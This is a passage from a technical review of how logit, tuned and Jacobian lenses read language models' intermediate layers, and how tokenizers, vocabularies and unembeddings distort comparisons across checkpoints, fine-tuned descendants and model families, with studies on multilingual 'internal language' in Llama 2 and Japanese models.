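| "The keys to the cabinet are", Pythia-6.9B | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| "The author that admires the senators likes", Pythia-1B | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 79% |
| "himself" or "herself", Pythia-6.9B | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 99% |

In the first two rows, the state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, but the outputs are at or below chance. The best other unembedding that He and colleagues found among the intermediate checkpoints doesn't help either. So an immature unembedding doesn't fully explain the problem at step 512, because the information lies along a direction that none of these unembeddings uses to tell the two verbs apart. The reflexive pronouns show no such gap at step 512, and by step 2,000 the outputs are slightly better than the probe.

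A probe can also find information that the model never uses, or that was present before training. For comparisons such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", probes reached 86–89% accuracy on an untrained Pythia-6.9B, so their near-perfect accuracy at the end of training is poor evidence that the model learned to compare numbers. For this reason, He and colleagues ran controls. On the simple agreement task, probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance.

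### When the unembedding takes shape

To find out when the unembedding itself develops, He and colleagues fitted one sparse dictionary to every token's row at 32 checkpoints. Each feature keeps its identity throughout training, but its direction, strength and associated tokens can change. The researchers then combined six measures of change, including how fast features grow or decay and how far their directions turn.

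In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of the way through training). The peak was higher than expected if the six measures changed at unrelated times ($p$ = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). It also appeared in 20 of 21 dictionaries fitted with different settings. In OLMo-2-7B, from another developer, the score peaked at 1–3% of training, but this peak could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.12).

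The rows also became organized by meaning around this time. He and colleagues took 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, and tested whether a classifier could recognize each category's tokens from their rows in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognizable by step 1,000.

### Changing only the unembedding's learning rate

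The swaps do not show whether the unembedding's own learning speed sets this timing. He and colleagues therefore trained small, 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights on the same text in the same order. Three of the runs differed only in the unembedding's learning rate.

| Learning rate of the unembedding | 0.25× | 1× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which the median feature is strongest | 128 | 64 | 32 |
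| Step by which outputs catch up with the probe | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Gain from the best later unembedding on step-256 states, in nats | 0.91 | at most 0.05 | none |
| Final validation loss, in nats | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.37 |

The probe here predicts how common the next token is, which is a much cruder property than grammatical number. At step 128, the loss of the 4× run was 2.08 nats below that of the 0.25× run, yet the final losses were almost equal. Comparing the models' outputs early in training would have made the 4× run look far ahead. Part of that lead may be real, because the unembedding's learning rate also changes the hidden states. But in the 0.25× run, applying a later unembedding to the same step-256 states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, so that part of the loss was due to the unembedding.

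In the finished models, the rows of the unembedding are on average twice as long in the 4× run as in the 0.25× run (1.85 and 0.93), while the learned factors in the normalization are smaller. These differences largely offset each other in the complete output stage, but a lens that skips the learned factors, as nostalgebraist's plots did, would reflect only the difference in row length.

All these experiments hold the vocabulary fixed, and they show that a shared vocabulary doesn't make readings comparable. Every token is common to both checkpoints and would seem to qualify as an anchor, yet the same hidden state gets a different top answer when a different checkpoint's unembedding decodes it. He and colleagues tested this only on final-layer states. The lag is largest in the first percent or so of training. After the reorganization, each checkpoint's own unembedding, or that of a neighboring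 checkpoint, decodes its states best, so the lag is a smaller worry for finished models than for early checkpoints. A likely exception is a finished model whose vocabulary developers later extend, as with Swallow, because each reading then combines old unembedding rows with new ones that have had far less training.

### Moving a fitted lens to a related model

Fine-tuning gives a milder test, since a fine-tuned model usually starts from its parent's weights and keeps the same vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on Meta's LLaMA 13B and moved it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, by copying the affine maps and using Vicuna's own unembedding. For comparison, they also trained a lens on Vicuna.

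On general web text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has little effect on the representations that the tuned lens uses.

That is good evidence for using one lens on both models, but it is about average agreement with the final output. If a token averages four bytes, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token, enough to change many individual readings. A small average error also doesn't guarantee a stable comparison, as DANGERLENS showed when a shared lens more than doubled a measured difference.

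Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later used the same combination with the Jacobian lens in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They studied models they had trained to have a quirk, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They fitted one lens per base model on Wikipedia text and decoded with the quirky descendant's unembedding. At the last layer, this gives exactly the descendant's logit lens. Their description of the procedure includes no test of how much error the transfer adds.

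They applied the lens to differences between the hidden states of the descendant and those of its base model. Leaving the normalization aside, at the last layer this gives a token the score

$$(w_v + \Delta w_v) \cdot \Delta h = w_v \cdot \Delta h + \Delta w_v \cdot \Delta h$$

This is the total change in the logit minus the term $\Delta w_v \cdot h$. All the weights were trainable, so fine-tuning could have instilled part of a quirk by changing the unembedding. If it did, the score would leave out part of that change. Decoding the same differences with the base model's unembedding as well would show how much the choice of unembedding matters, and would take almost no extra computation.

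Szablewski and colleagues found that lens scores varied widely between models with the same quirk, even though the researchers had matched how often the models showed it. Scores differed by training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. Since these models had the same vocabulary and similar behavior, a difference in lens scores doesn't imply a difference in how strongly the models show the behavior that the lens words suggest.

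### The vocabulary as a coordinate system

Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so applying one model's unembedding directly to another's states generally gives nonsense. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the vocabulary as the coordinate system. Models that share a tokenizer all give scores for the same list of tokens, whatever coordinates they use internally.

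They tested the idea on BERT models trained from different random seeds. They converted each layer's weight vectors into token scores, then averaged the absolute correlations between the two models' vectors for each pair of layers. An algorithm paired the layers one to one to maximize the total correlation. Most layers matched the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the conversion, the matching looked random.

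One can also use token scores to carry a hidden state from model A to model B:

$$h_B = W_B^{+} W_A h_A$$

Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the matrices that turn states into token scores, and $W_B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_B$. The formula computes the scores that model A gives every token and finds the state in B whose scores are closest to them. If B were a rotated copy of A, the formula would recover the rotation exactly.

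It worked much less well for real models. Dar and colleagues carried states from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, into the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 base, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The transfer involved no further training. Three of eleven random seeds reached about 70% accuracy when the states came from GPT-2 medium's top layers. The other eight did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing.

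Belrose and colleagues review earlier work on joining models, which found that a trained affine map can connect independently trained networks with little loss. The low success rate in the film-review test may therefore be due more to using the vocabulary as a coordinate system than to the hidden states. Token scores from two models have the same format, but identical scores may affect later layers differently. The BERT result holds for averages over whole layers, but comparing lens readings of single words requires stronger agreement.

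The method also needs a shared vocabulary. Models with different vocabularies generally assign different odds even to the tokens they share, so a map built from only the rows for those tokens would be biased from the start. Building it would also require at least as many shared tokens as B's state has entries.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Studying the tokenizer's effects requires models that are alike in other respects. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen such models, each with a different existing tokenizer. The tokenizers come from models including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and ByT5, which reads single bytes, and their vocabulary sizes range from 259 to more than 256,000. All the trained models have the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B, with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens,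 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

Altıntaş and colleagues merged all the vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" to give the models a common starting point. They removed differences in notation, such as the marks some tokenizers put before word fragments, and identified each token by its bytes. A token that occurs in several vocabularies has one index in the merged list, and its embedding starts with the same values in every model whose vocabulary includes it.

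The models also differ in other ways, because some quantities can't be held constant together. All were trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the ByT5 model and 471 for the Gemma 2 model. Training them on the same amount of text would have required different numbers of training steps. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models that way as a check and found that the amount of text affects accuracy but doesn't explain the differences in robustness described below. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, calculate that the models' total size also ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because of vocabulary size alone.

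Altıntaş and colleagues gave the models simple questions, such as the capital of France, and then versions with typing errors, missing accents or unusual formatting. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The average drop was 0.24. It was smallest, at 0.17, for TokenMonster, whose 32,000 tokens come from English text only, and largest, at 0.27, for Mistral's Tekken. For noise such as typing errors, the drop was 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. For styled Unicode characters, it averaged 0.53 but was only 0.11 with the XGLM tokenizer, which first converts such characters to plain ones. Scaling a model with the Llama tokenizer from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the average drop only from 0.26 to 0.22.

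Lopardo and colleagues tested the fourteen models on other benchmarks. Average scores across five languages differed by 4.5 percentage points between the best model and the worst, but scores on one benchmark of analogies ranged from 36% to 82%. Vocabulary size correlated significantly with performance only in Italian. Across this suite and two others, none of 29 proposed measures of a tokenizer, including the number of tokens per word, consistently predicted performance. These results give some reason to doubt that lens readings can be corrected with one number per tokenizer, although they concern benchmark scores rather than lenses.

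### A lens experiment these models permit

Researchers could use the same fourteen models to test directly how much a tokenizer changes lens readings. The simple questions suit this test because Altıntaş and colleagues chose them so that most of the models answer correctly. Researchers would apply the logit lens at every layer and record the usual quantities. They would also record the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer wherever both are single tokens in all the vocabularies compared. ByT5 would need byte-level scoring. At each layer, they would also train a probe to distinguish right from wrong answers, with the controls that He and colleagues used.

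If the probes gave similar results across models but the lens readings differed, the lens would be the likely cause. If both differed, the tokenizer would have changed the hidden states too, which is quite possible because it also determines how the prompt is split into tokens. In either case, the spread of the lens readings would be a useful baseline for comparing two model families, since a difference no larger than that spread could come from their tokenizers.

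TokSuite also allows a version of the comparison between Llama 2 and LLM-jp, with Chinese in place of Japanese. GPT-2's vocabulary covers few Chinese characters and Qwen 3's covers many, but the TokSuite models that use these two tokenizers were trained on the same mix of languages. If the model with GPT-2's tokenizer went through English on Chinese prompts and the model with Qwen 3's did not, that would show that a contrast like the one Zhong and colleagues reported can arise without any difference in the training mix. The comparison would have to account for the amount of text, because 15 billion tokens contain less Chinese when the tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces.

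TokSuite's tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. A suite by Lopardo and colleagues is better for that. Each of its models is trained on one of five languages, and the vocabularies range from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens under each of two tokenizer algorithms.

A stricter experiment would also keep the hidden states fixed. One could freeze a trained model and train a second unembedding, for a different vocabulary, on its final states at the positions where both tokenizers place a boundary. Both unembeddings could then decode the same intermediate states. Training the second one well would be difficult. When Belrose and colleagues trained new unembeddings for intermediate layers, these needed far more steps and larger batches than the maps of a tuned lens, and often gave worse predictions. The experiment would therefore need, as a control, a new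 unembedding trained in the same way for the original vocabulary. The difference between its readings and those of the original unembedding would indicate the effect of retraining, and only a larger difference under the other vocabulary would count as an effect of the vocabulary.

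## How the same lens behaves on different model families

Most published lens comparisons apply one method to several released models whose vocabularies, training texts and architectures all differ, so they rarely isolate the cause of a difference. However, some released models share a tokenizer, and vocabulary can't explain the differences between those.

### Where the logit lens failed

The logit lens worked on GPT-2, but when nostalgebraist tried it in 2021 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, the results weren't useful. Passing each hidden state through the model's last layer and then the unembedding helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the top tokens make no sense before layer 21, even with this change. The tuned lens gives sensible tokens at earlier layers.

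The lens failed in another way on both BLOOM, a multilingual model with a vocabulary of more than 250,000 tokens, and Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half of each model's layers, the lens's top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next one. Someone comparing the families might have concluded that GPT-2 starts predicting the next token early, while OPT is still processing its input in most of its layers.

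The vocabulary doesn't explain this contrast, because GPT-Neo and OPT use GPT-2's tokenizer, apart from a few special tokens. A likelier cause is the reuse of the embedding matrix as the unembedding. A hidden state that still contains the embedding of the last token read will then score highly against that token's row. But GPT-2 reuses its matrix too, so this can be only part of the explanation. Belrose and colleagues describe drift and rogue dimensions as general problems for the logit lens, but don't identify which affects which family.

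The tuned lens doesn't change the model or its unembedding, so its success shows that the predictions the logit lens missed were recoverable from the hidden states. Tuned-lens predictions also vary less than logit-lens predictions across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share the same architecture, training data and code. Some of the variation in the logit-lens predictions therefore came from the lens.

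Belrose and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. Earlier research with the logit lens had found that such examples harm predictions from middle layers less than the final output, but it could not include BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens failed on them. With the tuned lens, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models show the same pattern, with accuracy peaking at an early layer and falling to chance at the last.

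### A measure of bias

A lens can also favor some tokens regardless of the prompt. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the model's final probability for each token over a large text, giving $\bar p(v)$. They do the same for the lens at layer $\ell$, giving $\bar q_\ell(v)$, and compare the two averages:

$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = \sum_v \bar p(v)\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the average probability it gives to the tokens the model typically predicts is about 1/32 to 1/16 of what it should be (as a geometric mean, weighted by how likely each token is). By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. The tuned lens has a much lower bias than the logit lens.

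Belrose and colleagues also make an argument based on betting. If a lens showed a rational agent's beliefs at each layer, nobody could predict which way those beliefs would move next. With a biased lens, the movement is predictable, because the tokens to which it gives too much probability will lose some of it by the last layer. So a logit-lens trajectory on GPT-Neo doesn't show a rational agent updating its beliefs on evidence.

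A lens can have low bias and still read individual states poorly. Suppose a model answers "yes" with certainty on half its prompts and "no" on the other half. A lens that always gives each word 50% has zero bias, but it ignores the hidden state and is off by 1 bit on every prompt. The tuned lens also nearly ignores the hidden state in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where its advantage over the logit lens comes from a constant.

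The measure is also hard to compare across vocabularies. Merging tokens can lower its value but never raise it, so 4 bits over GPT-Neo's 50,000 tokens and 4 bits over BLOOM's 250,000 may not indicate the same amount of bias. Belrose and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare two lenses on one model, which avoids this problem.

### The Jacobian lens on open models

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six kinds of prompt they wrote, each requiring an unstated intermediate step. They checked how high each lens ranked the intermediate word at that lens's best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

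*JLence*, a reproduction published as code, applied the method to two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models. One test asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The table shows where each lens ranked "Paris" in the full vocabulary.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens, middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 |
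| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 |
| Gemma-2-9b | top by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 |

Within each model, both lenses use the same vocabulary, so vocabulary can't explain the difference between them. Raw ranks are harder to compare across models. A lens that ordered tokens at random would rank "Paris" around 76,000 on average in Qwen's vocabulary and around 128,000 in Gemma's, so part of the gap between the families comes from vocabulary size. But the two Qwen models share a vocabulary, and the logit lens still does far better on the smaller one. This might be because the smaller model reuses its embedding matrix and the larger one doesn't, but both Gemma models reuse theirs and the logit lens does badly on them. All these results come from a single prompt.

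*JLence* reports reproducing five of the paper's six main findings. The exception was the finding that removing the lens's directions in Claude damages flexible reasoning but leaves most automatic abilities intact. In Gemma-2-9b-it, removing them cut multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions cut it by 31.8%. *JLence* attributes the failure to the smaller models and to a simpler way of choosing the directions. If model size is the cause, the same word in a reading may stand for something that the larger model's reasoning depends on but the smaller model's doesn't.

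Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 text sequences and reported mixed results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors worked. The test on two-step factual questions did not clearly show an intermediate step, because swapping the final answer's direction in the hidden state changed the output more than swapping the intermediate answer's direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda suggests could be due to experimenter error or a less capable model. The vocabulary could also matter for arithmetic, because many tokenizers split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result such as 22 has no token of its own.

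Qwen's vocabulary probably did affect one other result. On puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda suspects that English-centered models have the same internal signal but no single token for it. If so, comparing lens readings could wrongly suggest that only Qwen has the concept. The experiment covers only Qwen, so it doesn't test this explanation.

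### A failed replication on GPT-2

On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. A test with 60 prompts scored each lens by the rank it gave to the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did better at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at one of the 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it was ahead by one rank. It was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions further on.

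Increasing the fitting text from 30 sequences to 150 changed almost nothing, but leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, while the logit lens's rank stayed below 50. The first few positions often have unusually large hidden states, which can dominate an average. Nanda's group left out the first four positions for that reason.

Much of the disagreement with Anthropic's result comes from the scoring. Gurnee and colleagues also measured agreement with the next-token prediction on Sonnet 4.5, and the Jacobian lens again did worst of the three. They consider this a strength, because the lens is supposed to show intermediate steps rather than the output. The GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate steps, but its result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is meant to capture those tokens.

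The next table compares the two lenses by agreement with the model's own next-token prediction, using each study's own measure.

| Model | Better agreement in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | Logit lens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Logit lens, or level |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jacobian lens (10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19) |
| Gemma-2-9b | Jacobian lens (11–14% against 6–8% in layers 19–26) |
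| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens |

Up to 9 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens seems to improve relative to the logit lens as models grow, but Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit this trend. The comparisons use different measures (rank, share of matching top tokens, KL divergence) and different fitting recipes. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer as the lens's target because including the last one sometimes added noise. Nobody has yet applied the same recipe and measure to all of these models, so the table can't show which property of a model makes one lens work better than the other.

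Rank scores can also mislead, because common tokens are often correct and a lens that always ranks them highly scores well without decoding the hidden state. In another variant of the GPT-2 test, which kept only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrix, the lens had the better rank score at 7 of 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens over all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas. The remaining entries came mainly from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

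### How deep an answer appears

Many comparisons of model families concern depth. *Prediction depth* is the number of layers after which the top token, or the top answer option, stops changing, and it depends heavily on the lens. For questions put to Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. On a task about duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Questions learned later in training thus tended to have a greater prediction depth under the tuned lens but a smaller one under the logit lens. The reversal must come from the lens, since the model, questions and vocabulary were the same.

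Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied published tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). They sorted each model's tokens by how often they occur in English Wikipedia, using that model's own tokenizer. In Pythia, the ten most common tokens make up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. The other models show a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them.

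The vocabulary is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text under all four tokenizers, so the groups are roughly comparable. The lens is a more serious concern. If an early state held no usable information, a tuned lens would do best by giving the model's average output, and its top token would always be the same common one. The finding may therefore show only that the lens can extract little from early states. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and common tokens still dominated. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of how the lens was trained, but it doesn't show that the model itself makes a prediction at layer 1.

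Their results on factual questions depend more directly on the tokenizer. They recorded the earliest layer at which the correct answer ranks first, and grouped the answers by number of tokens. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. Single-token answers appear around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, while the first token of a longer answer appears around layer 25 in both. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer appear around layers 27, 20 and 12.

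The published averages, in which Llama 3 recalls simple facts later than Pythia, come from two different sets of questions. Gupta and colleagues kept only correct answers, which left 1,397 single-token answers for Pythia and 1,868 for Llama 3. Llama 3 knows more facts, and its vocabulary is more than twice as large, so it can write more names as one token. The extra names are probably rarer, and rarer names may take longer to recall in any model. The averages therefore can't show whether the delay comes from the model or the questions. Restricting the comparison to facts that both models know and write as a single token would make the two sets of questions the same.

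Rarity may also explain part of the difference between short and long answers within a model. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings their own tokens, so answers split into several tokens tend to be less common, whether or not they require planning ahead. *Silent Dissent* has a similar selection effect. It removes tokens that two names in the same item share, and drops any record left with no token for a name. The set of remaining records therefore depends partly on whether the model is Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

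### Two ways to reduce the tokenizer's influence

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used multiple-choice questions and applied the softmax only to the answer letters:

$$p(\mathrm{A}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

All other tokens are excluded, so adding tokens to the vocabulary would not change these probabilities. The maximum entropy is also the same for every model. In tuned-lens readings of five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models, the chosen letter's probability rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers settled slightly later in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test condition, though most of the correlations were weak.

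Vocabulary size can't explain that result. But each model still has its own unembedding rows for the letters, and a lens may favor one letter for no good reason. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia's middle layers lean toward option A. Restricting the softmax to the four letters also shows only when one letter overtakes the others, which can happen at a layer where all four rank far below other words.

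Another approach is to support the lens with measurements that don't use it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the hidden state and how skipping a layer affects later computation. Layers in the second half change the state less, and skipping them has little effect on predictions for later tokens. The logit lens results agree with these measurements. The lens's KL divergence from the final output starts to fall near the middle of the network, and its top five tokens start to overlap with the final ones. Most of the main results come from ten mathematics problems, but the same patterns also appear in other Llama and Qwen models.

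These agreements rule out the vocabulary as the cause of the broad division into two halves, because neither the size of an update nor the effect of skipping a layer on later layers involves the unembedding. But they don't make the KL divergences of Llama and Qwen numerically comparable. Csordás and colleagues directly compare only models that share a vocabulary. They trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one, and layers at the same percentage of depth matched best. A shared tokenizer makes this simple because both models have the same tokens at the same positions. The result gives some support for comparing layers by percentage of depth, at least within one family.

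*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also stays within one family, using the logit lens and a lens-free measure to compare base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5. Versions of the same size have identical architectures. The paper finds that the models underuse their depth across sizes and training methods. Staying in one family largely rules out vocabulary as an explanation for differences between their readings, but each model still has its own unembedding weights. The paper calls for better-validated measures of depth.

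The Jacobian lens shows little of interest in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails so far from the final layer. On Qwen, Nanda's group found less clearly separated bands of layers. If readable content begins at different depths in two models, the difference could likewise be in what the layers contain or in how well the lens reads them.

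### When spaces look like reasoning

Tokenizers also determine what a model has to predict, which can distort an average over many positions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, show this with an experiment that perturbs layers instead of reading them. They compare solutions to school mathematics problems with Wikipedia articles. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they mix 20% of an average hidden state into each layer's output. They then measure the loss of accuracy in predicting the token three positions ahead. If $D$ is that loss, the contrast is

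$$(D_{\mathrm{early}}^{\mathrm{math}} - D_{\mathrm{early}}^{\mathrm{wiki}}) - (D_{\mathrm{late}}^{\mathrm{math}} - D_{\mathrm{late}}^{\mathrm{wiki}})$$

The value was positive in all five models checked, which seems to mean that early layers matter especially for mathematics. In three of the models, the tokens to be predicted were then divided into types.

| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
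|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The entire positive effect comes from whitespace, which makes up 8–10% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics text and under 3% in Wikipedia. In the mathematics text, perturbing the late layers makes the models predict a single space at 70–91% of positions, whatever the right answer is, so their accuracy on spaces rises from about 2% to 79–95%. This accidental gain makes the late layers look unimportant for mathematics, and so the early layers look important.

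The vocabulary contributes to this effect. In "The answer is 9", these tokenizers make the space before the number a separate token, whereas a tokenizer that combined the space and the number into one token would leave no space to predict. Li and colleagues show that whitespace causes the effect in each model, but they can't show how large it would be with such a tokenizer, because all three tokenizers produce many whitespace tokens. The effect also has not been shown to be a fault of lens readings, since the corresponding contrasts in the late layers were near zero when they applied the logit lens to the unperturbed models.

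The underlying problem applies to any average over tokens, though. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Suppose tokens of the first kind make up half of a text under one model's tokenizer and 40% under another's, and the rest are of the second kind. The average depth would be 12.5 layers for the first model and 14 for the second, even if each kind of token reached the top rank at the same layer in both.

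One can correct for this by computing the depth for each token type and giving each type the same weight in both models. When Li and colleagues gave both texts Wikipedia's mix of token types, the contrast turned negative for Qwen and Llama but stayed slightly positive for Gemma, where even a small share of whitespace outweighed everything else. Reporting the types separately is therefore useful as well.

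Matching token types may not be enough either. Using a different perturbation and ordinary next-token prediction, Li and colleagues found a small positive effect for content words in five models. The unperturbed models already predicted more of the content words in the mathematics text, so they had more correct predictions to lose there. When the researchers matched the share of correctly predicted words in both texts, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all five models. Model families also differ in accuracy, so a fair comparison of depth needs the same kinds of token and similar accuracy on them.

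## Which language a model appears to use in its middle layers

Vocabulary matters most when researchers infer a model's internal language from the tokens a lens produces. Much of this work is about whether a model trained mainly on English text uses English internally while it reads and writes another language. The researchers apply the same lens to models whose vocabularies cover languages very unevenly.

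### English before Chinese in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2's training text is about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur" ("flower"), for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the prompt pairs each Chinese word with itself, and the model repeats the last one. In the cloze task, the prompt describes something and the model names it.

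They wanted to identify each answer's language from a single token, so they searched Llama 2's vocabulary for one-token Chinese words with one-token English translations, and found 139. They also translated the words into German, French and Russian, and discarded any translation that began with the same token as the English word. Many of the translations take several tokens (45% of the French ones and 87% of the Russian ones), so a language's score is the total probability of all tokens that could begin its word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow".

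When the model translated into Chinese or filled in a Chinese cloze, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, where entropy was about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15. The English word's probability then rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability jumped in the last five layers and only then overtook it. All three model sizes showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, from another developer.

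Llama 2 has a token for each of these words in both languages, so missing Chinese tokens can't explain the English phase. The lens could still be biased toward English rows of the unembedding at these layers, because English words were the correct next token far more often during training.

In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, while for German, French and Russian the English word still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens. Their Estonian test counts against this as a full explanation, because only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers in the repetition task, much as Chinese did.

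### A concept space closer to English

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama 2 translates everything into English. They also measured *token energy*, which compares how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the rows of the unembedding and how closely the rows line up with each other:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \cos^2(w_v, h)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{u,v}\cos^2(w_u, w_v)}$$

In the 70B model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% at the point where Chinese overtook English. So for most of the network, much of the hidden state lies in directions that barely affect any token's score, and the logit lens can't show that part.

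They therefore propose three phases for the 70B model. In layers 1–40, the model builds up features of the input. In layers 41–70, it works in a "concept space" whose directions lie closer to English output tokens than to Chinese ones. In layers 71–80, it converts the concept into a word of the target language. In their view, the internal common language consists of concepts with a bias toward English. The lens reading alone can't show whether a state represents such a concept or an English word, because the English token scores highest in both cases.

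"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because that lens is trained to match the model's final output. If the model ends up writing 花 ("flower"), the lens learns to turn an English-leaning state into 花, which would erase the signal the study was meant to detect. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the tuned lens can't serve as the check, not that the logit lens is accurate.

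### Three models read in Japanese

The comparison by Zhong and colleagues of Llama 2 with LLM-jp included a third model, Swallow, the Japanese extension of Llama 2. All three have 13 billion parameters. They differ in vocabulary and in the amount of Japanese they were trained on:

| Model | Vocabulary | Training in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 0.1% of 2 trillion tokens |
| Swallow | 43,176 | Llama 2's, then 90% of 100 billion |
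| LLM-jp | 96,867 | 50% of 300 billion |

The researchers wrote 166 items in English, French, Japanese and Chinese and used the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues. When the answer was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers gave more probability to English than to Japanese, Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both, and LLM-jp's gave almost none to English in the repetition and cloze tasks.

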